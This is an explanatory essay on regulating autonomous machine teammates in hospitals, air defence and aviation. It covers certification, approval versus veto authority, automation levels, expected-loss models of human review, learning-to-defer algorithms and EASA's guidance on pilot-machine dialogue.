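# Regulating autonomous teammates in critical operations: certification, dialogue and the division of authority between operators and machines

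## What an autonomous teammate is

An autonomous teammate is a machine that shares a task with people and can choose actions or recommendations without step-by-step instruction. Engineers have worked for about half a century on its predecessors, supervisory control systems, in which a person oversees an automated process and intervenes when something goes wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Newer machines recommend a treatment, a diversion airport or a target, so the operator (the person working with the machine during the task) must now judge proposals as well as watch a process.

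On a hospital ward, software might read a patient's vital signs and laboratory results, estimate a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommend antibiotics at once. The patient does not look very ill to the doctor. If the software is right, the patient could die while the doctor waits for another test. But a doctor who treats on every alert will give strong drugs to many people who do not need them.

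An air-defence crew may have only seconds to decide whether to fire when its system classes a radar track as an incoming missile and recommends firing. If the track is actually a friendly aircraft, firing kills the people in it, but holding fire against a real missile may kill the people in its path. The Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, an incident that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists among the disasters of excessive autonomy.

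Both cases raise a question of certification, meaning a formal finding by an authorised body that a product, person or operation meets stated requirements. Somebody approved the software and somebody trained the doctor, but it is much less clear who has found that the two decide well together. Both cases also raise a question of dialogue, such as whether the doctor can ask what drove the estimate, object that the patient had surgery yesterday, and get a revised answer. The dialogue interface is whatever lets operator and machine exchange reasons, questions, objections and alternatives. The third question is authority, meaning whose decision takes effect when operator and machine disagree and there is no time left to check. The weapons crew is arguably worse placed than the doctor here, because the doctor can go and look at the patient, while much of what the crew knows comes from the same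 sensors as the recommendation.

### Tool or teammate

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, uses nearly the same definition, as does *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) for teams of humans and autonomous agents. To count as a team, each party's work must rely on the other's, so that the task goes better with both present or is impossible without both.

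Team members can be interdependent to different degrees. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) borrows a classification from the psychology of human teams, in which members may contribute separately to a pooled result, act in sequence, go back and forth in pairs, or all work jointly at once. A sepsis alert that the doctor accepts or dismisses is sequential because the software acts first and the doctor second. For the doctor's objection to change the recommendation, the two would have to go back and forth.

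A teammate also needs some freedom to choose. Neogi and colleagues set a demanding standard: the machine must scan its surroundings, analyse them, decide and learn from what happens. They wrote that current systems fell short of it. A lower threshold makes more sense for a regulator, because software that merely ranks three options has already shaped the decision. This holds even if the software is nominally a decision support system, meaning that it informs or recommends a decision which a person formally makes. A doctor who has thirty seconds and no way to check the recommendation makes the decision in little more than a formal sense.

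The remaining ingredient is two-way communication, the one existing systems most often lack. Hughes and Habli reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams. The most common human role was to accept or reject a recommendation (18 studies). The AI advised in 32 studies and managed others in two. None of the 54 involved negotiation, which their classification defines as parties in conflict seeking agreement. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert is in that position. Their search covered only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, up to April 2025, so it will have missed relevant work that uses similar terms.

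The same review gives a reason to be cautious about laboratory results in general. Games were the most common application, with ten studies, while aviation, military and space work had seven combined, and 34 studies paired one person with one AI. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer freely between teams that have little in common beyond the label. They also find the standard definitions too abstract to use, because it is hard to see how a designer would apply "acting as team members" to tell a teammate from a tool.

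### The dispute over the word

Some researchers think the word "teammate" should be dropped. Shneiderman says that computers are not teammates, and argues that designers who give up the metaphor will build better machines and leave human responsibility clearer. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) gives a more basic reason. A person who relies on a teammate, whether human or machine, can be harmed if that teammate fails, but a machine runs no such risk. Because a machine has "nothing to lose, and nothing to gain" and punishment does not deter it, judgement has to stay with people, who are vulnerable. On this view, a machine cannot meaningfully answer for a death, and calling it a teammate encourages people to forget this.

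Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* raises another concern, arguing that human-like language encourages over-reliance on a system and hides the accountability of the people who built it. Some evidence supports this, though it comes from low-stakes work. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of how designers and developers use language models, one user researcher said that once the model feels like a collaborator "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Participants still found the teammate framing productive for brainstorming, provided the final judgement clearly belonged to a person.

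The framing can also improve behaviour. *Foundational concepts* describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, who told some participants to treat a partner as a teammate and others to direct it as they would a tool. Those with a "teammate" sent significantly more messages about the task, and they sent as many to an autonomous system as to a human. The extra messages are useful if operators catch errors by talking about them. But the framing did not produce every part of human teamwork, since participants sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to human partners.

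Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, offers the most developed reply to the objection about responsibility. He concedes its premise that machines execute processes and do not act in the moral or legal sense. He compares them to military dogs, which are opaque, somewhat unpredictable and capable of disobeying, yet work closely with soldiers. If a dog bites someone, its handler is answerable. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque machines in war or medicine are handlers too, with a duty to know the machine well enough to judge when to let it act on its own. He argues that this knowledge comes largely from familiarity and does not require a view into the machine's inner workings.

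The reply shows that "teammate" need not mean "bearer of responsibility", but it is less convincing on whether the handler can always fulfil the duty. A handler gets to know a dog over months, whereas a software update can change a machine between two shifts. A doctor who sees a rare kind of alert twice a year is unlikely to develop a feel for it. The power to intervene is also of little use to an operator who has no time to use it. Wood allows that the analogy is imperfect and treats it as a starting point. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* uses a different metaphor, the "sidekick", which both does work and helps others do it. For certification, the choice of term matters much less than which person answers for the outcome and whether that person had the means to affect it.

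### Authority, responsibility and the watching operator

Authority is the power to make a decision take effect, and it may lie with the operator, the machine or each in turn. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome, in law or within the organisation. Neogi and colleagues describe how, when automation gives one agent the authority to carry out an activity while another answers for the result, the responsible agent takes on the extra task of monitoring the other. Their example is an automated hover mode for aircraft that are hard to control in the change from wing-borne to vertical flight. Depending on its design (it might, for instance, engage by itself below a certain ground speed), the mode can weaken the pilot's grasp of the situation and force frequent checks of the displays. Wood's handler is in a similar position whenever the machine acts first.

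Most of the systems that regulators worry about divide authority between operator and machine in one of two ways. Under approval, often called "human in the loop", the machine acts only after the operator agrees. Under veto, or "human on the loop", the machine acts unless the operator stops it in time. The two differ when the operator does nothing, because of confusion, distraction or a second emergency. A machine that needs approval would then not give a patient antibiotics or launch a missile, whereas one subject only to a veto would go ahead. Either default can do harm. Which does less depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one would be worse, and that can differ from one case to the next.

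The choice is harder when a decision is time-critical, meaning that its value falls sharply within the time a person needs to check it. Although Shneiderman insists on human control, he lists defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers among the applications that leave no time for human intervention. For these he asks instead for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. In the debate over weapons, the demand that human authority be more than nominal is usually called "meaningful human control".

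An operator who has time to check a machine's output may still not check it properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) calls it the biggest risk of human-machine teams, and adds that people may favour an automated suggestion even over correct information that contradicts it. Requiring an operator's approval therefore does not guarantee that the operator has assessed the output. The operator also needs situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and long periods of passive watching reduce it. Neogi and colleagues point out that the Fitts report, usually cited for the claim that humans are bad at monitoring, found them to be poor *passive* monitors, which leaves open how well they would do with a better-designed task.

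### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known attempt to put all this on a scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the condensed form that later writers use, the ten levels run as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
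3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the human.
8. It acts and informs the human only if the human asks.
9. It acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The distinction that matters most in the ward and the air-defence unit, between approval (level 5) and veto (level 6), is a single step on the scale.

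A machine can also be highly automated in one part of a task and barely automated in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided tasks into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An air-defence system might collect radar returns and classify tracks with no human help, recommend a shot, and leave the launch to the crew. The paper also argued that automation changes human work rather than simply replacing it. Much research has looked for a favourable intermediate level of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, tested various levels in a simulated control task, because intermediate levels were thought to keep the operator involved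 and so preserve situation awareness.

Critics have raised several objections to the scales. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing teams, largely because they leave out how the members depend on each other. Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to automation implies a trade-off that need not exist, since a surgical robot can be highly automated and still give the surgeon finer control. Jamieson and Skraaning question, on empirical grounds, whether levels predict human performance well enough to guide design in complex workplaces. Shneiderman also cites the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and in 2012 judged the levels "unproductive" as a basis for planning development, and Sheridan himself, who wrote in 2000 that people had taken the list more seriously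 than expected.

Johnson and Shneiderman agree on this even though they are on opposite sides of the dispute over the word "teammate" and Shneiderman names Johnson as an opponent. The ten levels describe a team poorly because none of them has a place for a doctor's objection. The operator can approve, veto or, at level 8, ask what the machine has already done, but cannot ask why or propose something else. Two sepsis systems could both be at level 4 even if one gives its reasons and revises its estimate while the other just shows a red box. The levels are still a handy shorthand for who must do what before an action takes effect, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI applications into levels of its own.

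### Product, person and operation

Regulators can approve products, people or operations. Products include aircraft types, medical software and weapons. Regulators approve people by, for example, licensing pilots or registering doctors. An operation is the way an organisation uses products and people together, including its procedures, staffing, training and limits on when and where the work may go ahead.

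The division works well as long as the product is a tool. Neogi and colleagues show that civil aviation relies heavily on this assumption. American rules for large aeroplanes are based on the assumption that the aircraft is the tool of a pilot who is responsible for its safe operation. They require equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the flight crew intervene as the task demands. Even so, approval of the product depends partly on assumptions about people. When engineers analyse what could fail, they must record how they expect the crew to respond to each failure, and that response counts towards the case that the aircraft is safe. Crews do not always respond as designers anticipate. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked the industry's standards committees to address the problem, but Neogi and colleagues could still point to no well-established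 guidance on how to validate such assumptions. There is also no long history to draw on for new divisions of work between pilot and machine.

In the air-defence case, the most important property is whether a crew can recognise a wrong recommendation in the seconds available. This depends on the display, which falls under the approval of the product, on what the crew has practised, which falls under the approval of persons, and on how many tracks one operator has to watch at the end of a long shift, which falls under the approval of the operation. Each approval can be sound on its own terms while the combination fails, because each takes the other two as given.

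Written procedures do not cover every equipment malfunction. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots' interventions averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of those events, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or defined procedure existed for the malfunction. The pilots had to supply a response that was in neither the aircraft's design nor the operating manual. A machine that takes over part of their work may remove the conditions that let them do this. The aircraft in the NASA paper will often fly with one pilot, who has more automation than today's crews but no colleague to cross-check decisions. That colleague would have been licensed and trained to work in a crew, whereas the software that takes over some of the same work enters service as part of the aircraft, under rules that treat it as the pilot's equipment.

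## Models of who should decide when time is short

Engineers have long treated the choice between asking the operator and letting the machine act as partly a matter of calculation. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a criterion for whether a person or an automatic system should detect a failure, based on how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions. The criterion is for choosing one or the other, but a hospital ward or an air-defence unit has both, so it needs to compare a machine acting alone with the same machine checked by a person.

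### An expected-loss comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine recommends an action, such as giving antibiotics, and is right with probability q. A reviewer catches a wrong recommendation with probability d and mistakenly rejects a right one with probability f. A wrong action does harm W, failing to take a right one does harm M, and waiting for the review does harm D. Suppose also that rejecting a wrong recommendation does no harm, because doing nothing was the right course.

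If the machine acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − q)·W. Under approval there is a loss of (1 − q)·(1 − d)·W from errors the reviewer misses, plus q·f·M from right recommendations the reviewer rejects, plus D. Approval therefore does better when

(1 − q)·d·W > q·f·M + D

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm the review causes. With q = 0.95, d = 0.6, f = 0.1, M = 100 and W = 100, the sides are 3 and 9.5 + D, so the machine should act without approval. If W is 1,000 instead, the sides are 30 and 9.5 + D, so requiring approval is better as long as D is below 20.5. Even if the review took no time, W would have to exceed about 317 for the review to reduce harm overall.

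Even a reviewer who catches most errors and rarely rejects good advice can do more harm than good, because there are nineteen right recommendations for every wrong one, and so far more chances to spoil a good decision than to stop a bad one. When W and M are equal, as they roughly might be for an air-defence crew if either mistake kills a similar number of people, d has to be more than nineteen times f for the review to help. A crew that catches 60% of wrong recommendations could then reject only about 3% of right ones.

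Both d and f depend on how much time the reviewer has. The table keeps q = 0.95, M = 100 and W = 1,000, and applies a penalty of half a unit for each second of delay. Its values for how a reviewer improves with time are invented.

| Time for review | d | f | Harm prevented | Harm from wrong rejections | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 19 | 2.5 | Machine acts |
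| 30 seconds | 0.6 | 0.1 | 30 | 9.5 | 15 | Approval |
| 60 seconds | 0.7 | 0.08 | 35 | 7.6 | 30 | Machine acts |

With five seconds to decide, the reviewer mostly says yes and is little better than chance at telling which actions to approve. With sixty seconds the reviewer judges well, but the delay cancels the benefit. If each second of delay subtracted one unit instead of half a unit, requiring approval would be the worse option in all three rows.

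If the operator doesn't decide in time, a system that requires approval does nothing, which loses M if the recommendation was right. A system with a veto window acts, which loses W if the recommendation was wrong. The machine should therefore act without an answer when (1 − q)·W is less than q·M. With W = 1,000, the two sides are 50 and 95, so the machine should act if no answer comes, even though it can still be worth asking the operator first. W would have to exceed 1,900 before the machine should hold back by default.

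I would not rely on that result, because operators probably hesitate most over cases that look strange, and the machine may well be wrong more often in those. If unanswered recommendations are right only 90% of the time, the two sides become 100 and 90, and the default reverses. A veto window also delays every case by its full length unless the operator can release the action early. If the operator reaches a verdict in half the cases, the window is better than immediate action only while the loss from delay is less than 10.25, half of the earlier limit.

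### The rejected take-off

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a model of a decision in which the better choice can change within seconds. An engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, and the pilot must either stop or take off and make an emergency landing. Under the standard rule, the pilot stops if the aircraft is below the take-off decision speed, V1, and otherwise continues. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

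The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start pulling back the throttles. In Inagaki's model, the sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can also misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, or hesitate over whether the alert is true. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation.

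Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances. This fits the inequality, since pausing to think does little harm early in the take-off run but a great deal near the end.

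Inagaki also concluded that leaving the pilot in charge throughout would require a different display. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies when there is little time. A display that reads "Go" or "Abort" removes that step, although in later experiments a better display alone did not match the accuracy of shifting authority. Such a display also leaves the pilot with less to decide than it seems, because a pilot who sees "Abort" and has one second to act is mostly carrying out the computer's decision.

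### Authority that shifts with the situation

In adaptive automation, control of a task passes between person and machine according to set criteria. Inagaki sorts these criteria by what triggers the change. One trigger is a critical event, such as an incoming attack. The Aegis naval combat system, for example, has a manual mode, a mode that automates everything except pressing the fire button, which a person does, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time for a person to act. Other designs measure the operator's workload, for example through heart rate or pupil size, or predict it from a model of human performance. Critical events are the easiest triggers to implement, but they ignore differences between operators. Workload measurements reflect those differences but come only after the operator needed help.

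Somebody or something must also decide when to make the switch. Letting the operator decide preserves human authority, but Inagaki cites an objection from William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids. A person who has attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task without it. Letting the computer decide avoids this problem, but computers can fail, so the operator then has to monitor the computer as well. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in aircraft gives the pilot the first chance to respond and takes control only if the pilot does not.

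One simulation of an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator compared a machine that waits for the operator's approval, one that acts unless the operator vetoes it, and one that acts first and informs the operator afterwards. The veto gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, while acting first gave the lowest mental workload, so even within one procedure the best arrangement depends on what the designer wants to minimise. In adaptive systems, switching control back and forth between operator and machine too quickly disrupts performance, and an operator who misjudges which condition triggered a switch will not understand what the machine is doing.

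*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) makes the fullest formal case for letting the machine take over. Its example is a driver who has not braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger and detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking needs only the first two steps. To use invented numbers again, if the computer recognises 95% of dangers and detects an inactive driver 99% of the time, and drivers heed 80% of warnings, the warning prevents about 75% of accidents and automatic braking about 94%.

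I think the argument does not fully support its conclusion that machine-initiated control is "indispensable". It includes the chance of needless braking when the road is safe, and the risk that this could cause a rear-end collision, but it doesn't account for how common safe roads are. If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous and the computer wrongly detects danger in one safe situation in 1,000, it will brake needlessly about ten times for each real emergency. Whether that is acceptable depends on the losses, which the comparison leaves out.

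Inagaki and Sheridan also report a driving-simulator study in which the computer made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. They favour a compromise in which the steering wheel stiffens but the driver can still turn it.

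### Bainbridge's ironies

The inequality treats the reviewer's ability as fixed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives reasons to think that this ability declines as the machine improves. She wrote mainly about process plants, where designers considered operators unreliable, so they automated what they could and left operators the tasks that they didn't know how to automate. Operators then had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

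Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, so a once-experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be inexperienced when an emergency comes. It also requires a detailed picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information. Monitoring is also hard, because even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

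If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and more accurately, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. Bainbridge calls such checking "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, even though the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

In the inequality, raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 with the other W = 1,000 values unchanged cuts the harm prevented from 30 to 6. Wrong rejections then cause 9.9 in harm, so requiring approval does more harm than good even if approval is instantaneous. If lack of practice also halves d, the harm prevented falls to 3. This could equally be a reason to drop the reviewer or to spend more on keeping the reviewer skilled. Bainbridge leans towards the latter where there is time to think. She suggests hands-on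 control during each shift or practice on simulators, and observes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

She wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, for failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. This option is missing from the inequality, which presupposes that the machine already exists.

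### Algorithms that learn when to defer

Computer scientists have built a similar comparison into software, using an approach called "learning to defer". A classifier predicts an answer, and a second component decides for each case whether to use that answer or hand the case to a human expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. The rule treats all errors as equally serious and applies no penalty for delay. Its advantage over the inequality above is that it uses probabilities for the particular case, whereas q = 0.95 is an average over easy and hard cases.

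*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) again includes the cost of delay. In its model, a language model either answers a query or sends it to a queue for experts. The best policy defers when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the extra waiting that this query causes for later ones. Since experts in the model are always right, this is the inequality with d = 1 and f = 0, except that D grows with the queue. The same doubtful answer might therefore go to an expert when the queue is short and straight to the user when it is long.

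A system that defers some of a language model's cases to human experts learns whether the model was right only in those cases. If the model is right by luck early on, the system may stop deferring and never discover that the model is less reliable than it seemed. The algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough expert answers. On medical questions, taking into account the queue of cases waiting for experts greatly reduced the extra losses during learning when experts could not keep up.

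Experts' accuracy changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The team's method tracks such changes and gives the machine more cases when the expert is performing badly. On chest X-rays, it raised a standard accuracy score, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to 0.837. With a pattern of changes taken from emergency-department work, the score rose from 0.774 to 0.807.

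Those gains come from simulated radiologists, whose fatigue the researchers exaggerated to make differences between methods visible. When they replayed the real answers of three people labelling everyday images, accuracy improved by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from noise. In related work, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes a fatigue curve for the expert, while *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows experts to become unavailable as well as less accurate.

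Evidence from real clinicians is thin. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first test of learning to defer on real medical data with human annotations. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reports a more worrying 2025 result by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. If that holds up, an algorithm cannot rely on an earlier measure of a doctor's performance to decide when to defer, because the way it hands over a case changes how well the doctor performs.

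This is also in tension with Bainbridge, because a system that takes cases away from a tired expert also takes away practice. Mou and colleagues point out that the system may not detect when the expert has recovered, because it measures the expert's accuracy only on the cases it hands over. They also warn that shifting cases to the machine reduces human oversight if the machine is wrong, and they want experts to remain able to override it.

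### Assumptions and omissions

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's check of the road and its check of the driver fail independently, so they multiply the probabilities. That assumption is fairly plausible for a radar and a brake sensor, but much less so for an air-defence crew whose information comes from the same sensors as the recommendation. Suppose bad sensor data cause half of the wrong recommendations, and the crew catches only 10% of those but 60% of the rest. The overall share caught, d, is then 0.35, and with W = 1,000 the longest delay at which approval is still worthwhile drops from 20.5 to 8. A test that includes only software faults would not show this drop.

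The error rates are also hard to measure. Estimating d requires observing how reviewers respond to wrong recommendations, and a good machine makes few of them. At q = 0.95, a trial of 1,000 recommendations would include about 50 wrong ones. If reviewers catch 30, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.74, and the longest acceptable delay for approval could be anywhere from about 14 to 27. A hospital could insert deliberate errors to get more data, but reviewers who know about the test may be more alert than usual.

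Somebody has to choose W and M. In the worked example, raising W from 100 to 1,000 reversed the answer, even though the machine and the reviewer stayed the same. Engineers cannot determine from test data how much worse it is to shoot down a friendly aircraft than to let a missile through, and different people often bear the two losses. Whoever sets these values settles much of the question of who has authority before any operator starts work, so a certifier should at least know who chose them and why.

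Some people would reject this kind of model for certain decisions. They hold, for instance, that a person must make any decision to kill, whatever the error rates, a claim with its own legal and ethical literature on delegating force. The claim is closer to a constraint on who may decide than to a very large W, because for any finite W a sufficiently accurate machine would still be given the decision. Weaker versions appear elsewhere. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Bainbridge expected people to remain in high-risk systems partly because the public would not accept the systems without them.

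A person with two seconds to decide can press a button but can exercise very little judgement. I find that a convincing objection to a rule that merely requires human approval, but it does not defeat the moral claim, because a commander can decide in advance, with time to think, whether to switch a ship's defences to automatic and under what conditions. This is a human decision about a class of cases, but it seems to me a real one only if the class is narrow enough for the commander to foresee what the system will do.

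Like the ten levels of automation, these models do not account for an operator's objection. A doctor who can tell the software about yesterday's surgery might change the recommendation itself, which would raise q as well as d. But the exchange takes time. Inagaki cites early studies in which operators who told the computer their plans gained a more precise shared understanding but risked a higher workload.

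## Designs for explanation and negotiation

An operator must know enough about a recommendation to object to it usefully. Suppose a pilot is flying alone to Easton in a small electric passenger aircraft when a battery starts to overheat. The remaining charge will probably last 14 minutes but might last only 10. Easton is 11 minutes ahead and has a long runway and a fire crew. Northfield is 6 minutes back and has neither. The machine recommends Northfield, but the pilot would rather continue to Easton.

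To judge the recommendation, the pilot needs to know:

- what the machine observed, here a rising battery temperature and a falling charge
- what it proposes, which is to turn back to Northfield
- why, which is that Easton is out of reach if the low estimate of the charge is right
- how sure it is, which the range of 10 to 14 minutes conveys
- what the alternatives are and why they rank lower
- how long the pilot has to decide
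- what the machine will do if the pilot does not answer.

The deadline here is two minutes. Each minute of flight towards Easton uses a minute of charge and adds a minute to the trip back to Northfield, so after two minutes the trip back takes eight minutes and the charge may last only eight minutes.

In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper (March 2024), which is non-binding guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests what an explanation might contain. Its list includes the goal of the action, the assumptions behind the system's training, the weight of each factor in the reasoning, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of the data. Other objectives cover alternatives and confidence in the output. The list omits the deadline for a response and what happens if the pilot doesn't give one. Without knowing whether the system will treat silence as consent, a pilot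 cannot tell whether it is safe to take more time to decide.

### EASA's dialogue objectives

Under Objective HF-01, the machine should build its own representation of the situation, including the operator's state. EASA doesn't call this "situation awareness", to avoid personifying the machine. Under HF-02, the machine should use this representation to improve the operator's awareness, selecting information to suit the phase of flight, the task and the operator's requests.

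HF-03 calls for a shared picture that reflects the operator's own and for a machine that changes its picture when the operator asks. The pilot could then enter a fact that the sensors missed, such as a disabled aircraft on Northfield's runway. But a mistaken pilot could also overwrite the only independent picture on board. A safer design would keep the sensor data and the pilot's claim side by side and show where they conflict.

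Airlines already require one pilot to cross-check certain decisions by the other. HF-04 applies this to the machine, which should ask the operator for a cross-check where procedures require one. The request has to come early enough for the operator to intervene, and through a channel the operator isn't already using, such as a display when the pilot is listening to the radio.

HF-05 covers complex situations in normal operations, where a busy pilot may fixate on one solution. The machine should recognise a weaker plan and argue for a better one, comparing the two on measures such as time, workload and distance. If the pilot rejects the proposal, the machine should act on the rejection. HF-06 covers abnormal situations such as system failures and extreme weather. The machine should then identify the problem and its root cause, propose a way to resolve it and explain the consequences, including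 what the operator will lose if the machine itself has to be switched off.

Under HF-06, the machine should also be able to process and act on the operator's arguments. This comes closest to what the doctor with the sepsis alert needed, but the suggested means of compliance cover only the machine's diagnosis. They do not explain how a manufacturer could show that its machine had interpreted an argument correctly, or how much weight the machine should give it, and anyone certifying the dialogue would need a test for both.

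Under HF-07, the machine should detect the operator's poor decisions in time-critical situations, then alert and assist. EASA suggests recognising time-critical situations from the phase of flight, the operator's rate of interaction with the system, and stress in the operator's voice. It also accepts that a decision can be judged only against the information the person had and the goals they were balancing. This makes the objective hard to meet. If the pilot has heard on the radio that Northfield's runway is blocked and the machine has no record of the call, the machine will class a reasonable choice of Easton as a poor one. The alert would use up time that the pilot needs to explain the choice.

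Under EASA's HF-08, a machine should be able to propose alternatives and support them with reasons. The operator and machine may work towards a solution together, or work separately and compare results at the end. Working separately takes longer, but it lets the operator form a view before the machine's answer can influence it, an advantage EASA does not discuss.

HF-09 lets the division of tasks change during the operation. A pilot might hand over radio communication for the rest of the flight, or ask the machine for a single check while busy with something else. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a digital air traffic controller that coordinates the division of tasks with a human colleague. *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that in DLR's simulations such teams could handle up to 25% more traffic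 than the current maximum for a sector. That figure covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the flexible division of tasks contributed.

EASA wrote HF-01 to HF-09 for systems at its Level 2B, collaboration, where operator and machine share a goal and adjust their strategies together. At Level 2A, cooperation, the machine follows a predefined division of tasks and communication matters less. EASA places an assistant that offers the best diversion option lower still, at Level 1B, where the machine supports a human decision. The pilot of the electric aircraft would therefore be due an explanation, but the machine would not necessarily have to be able to take in an objection. This line is awkward because, with two minutes left, a recommendation that the pilot cannot correct may influence the outcome as much as an action by the machine would.

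### Speech and the timing of explanations

EASA treats natural speech as flexible but risky. Operators do not have to learn commands and can ask for clarification, but either side may misinterpret the other. Under HF-10, the machine should therefore acknowledge the operator's intention as it has interpreted it, so that the operator can catch a mistake. Under HF-11 and HF-12, it should watch for signs that the operator has missed part of a message or wrongly inferred its meaning. One sign would be several similar requests in a short time. Under HF-13, the machine should resolve the problem, for example by rephrasing, asking a question or highlighting a value on the display.

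Under HF-14, a speaking machine should also stay quiet when the operator is talking to someone else, unless it has an urgent message. Under HF-15, it should provide information about its capabilities and limits, because human-like speech can lead operators to expect too much of it.

The alternative to natural speech is a spoken language with a small vocabulary and fixed syntax, like that of radio calls between pilots and controllers. Each message identifies a parameter and gives its value, with a qualifier if necessary, and the receiver acknowledges it. Errors are easier to notice because everyone knows what form a message should take. But operators have to remember the commands, so under HF-16 the syntax should be easy to learn and apply. Both kinds of speech are unreliable in a noisy cockpit or when stress changes the pilot's voice. EASA therefore wants operators to be able to turn off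 natural speech and use another channel, and notes that fixed-syntax speech is no substitute in those conditions.

The timing of an explanation matters as much as its form. EASA recommends informing the crew before any action that affects the conduct of the flight. For instance, a machine should notify the crew before lowering the landing gear, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. The machine can give information about long-term strategy while it acts. But in a time-critical situation, EASA sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation, and allows the machine to explain afterwards.

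Together, these recommendations leave operators with the least explanation when they have the least chance to check. EASA's partial answer is "latent explainability", meaning knowledge from training that lets operators work out for themselves why the machine is acting as it is. This can work in situations that operators have practised but, like the familiarity Wood expects of handlers, it helps less with rare faults or after a software update.

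### What the later drafts keep and change

EASA followed Issue 2 with a formal proposal in November 2025, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists human factors among the proposal's areas of guidance. In Halldale's trade article on the proposal, *Navigating the Runway*, EASA calls operational explainability and human-centred design key elements because operators have to understand a system's limits and intervene safely.

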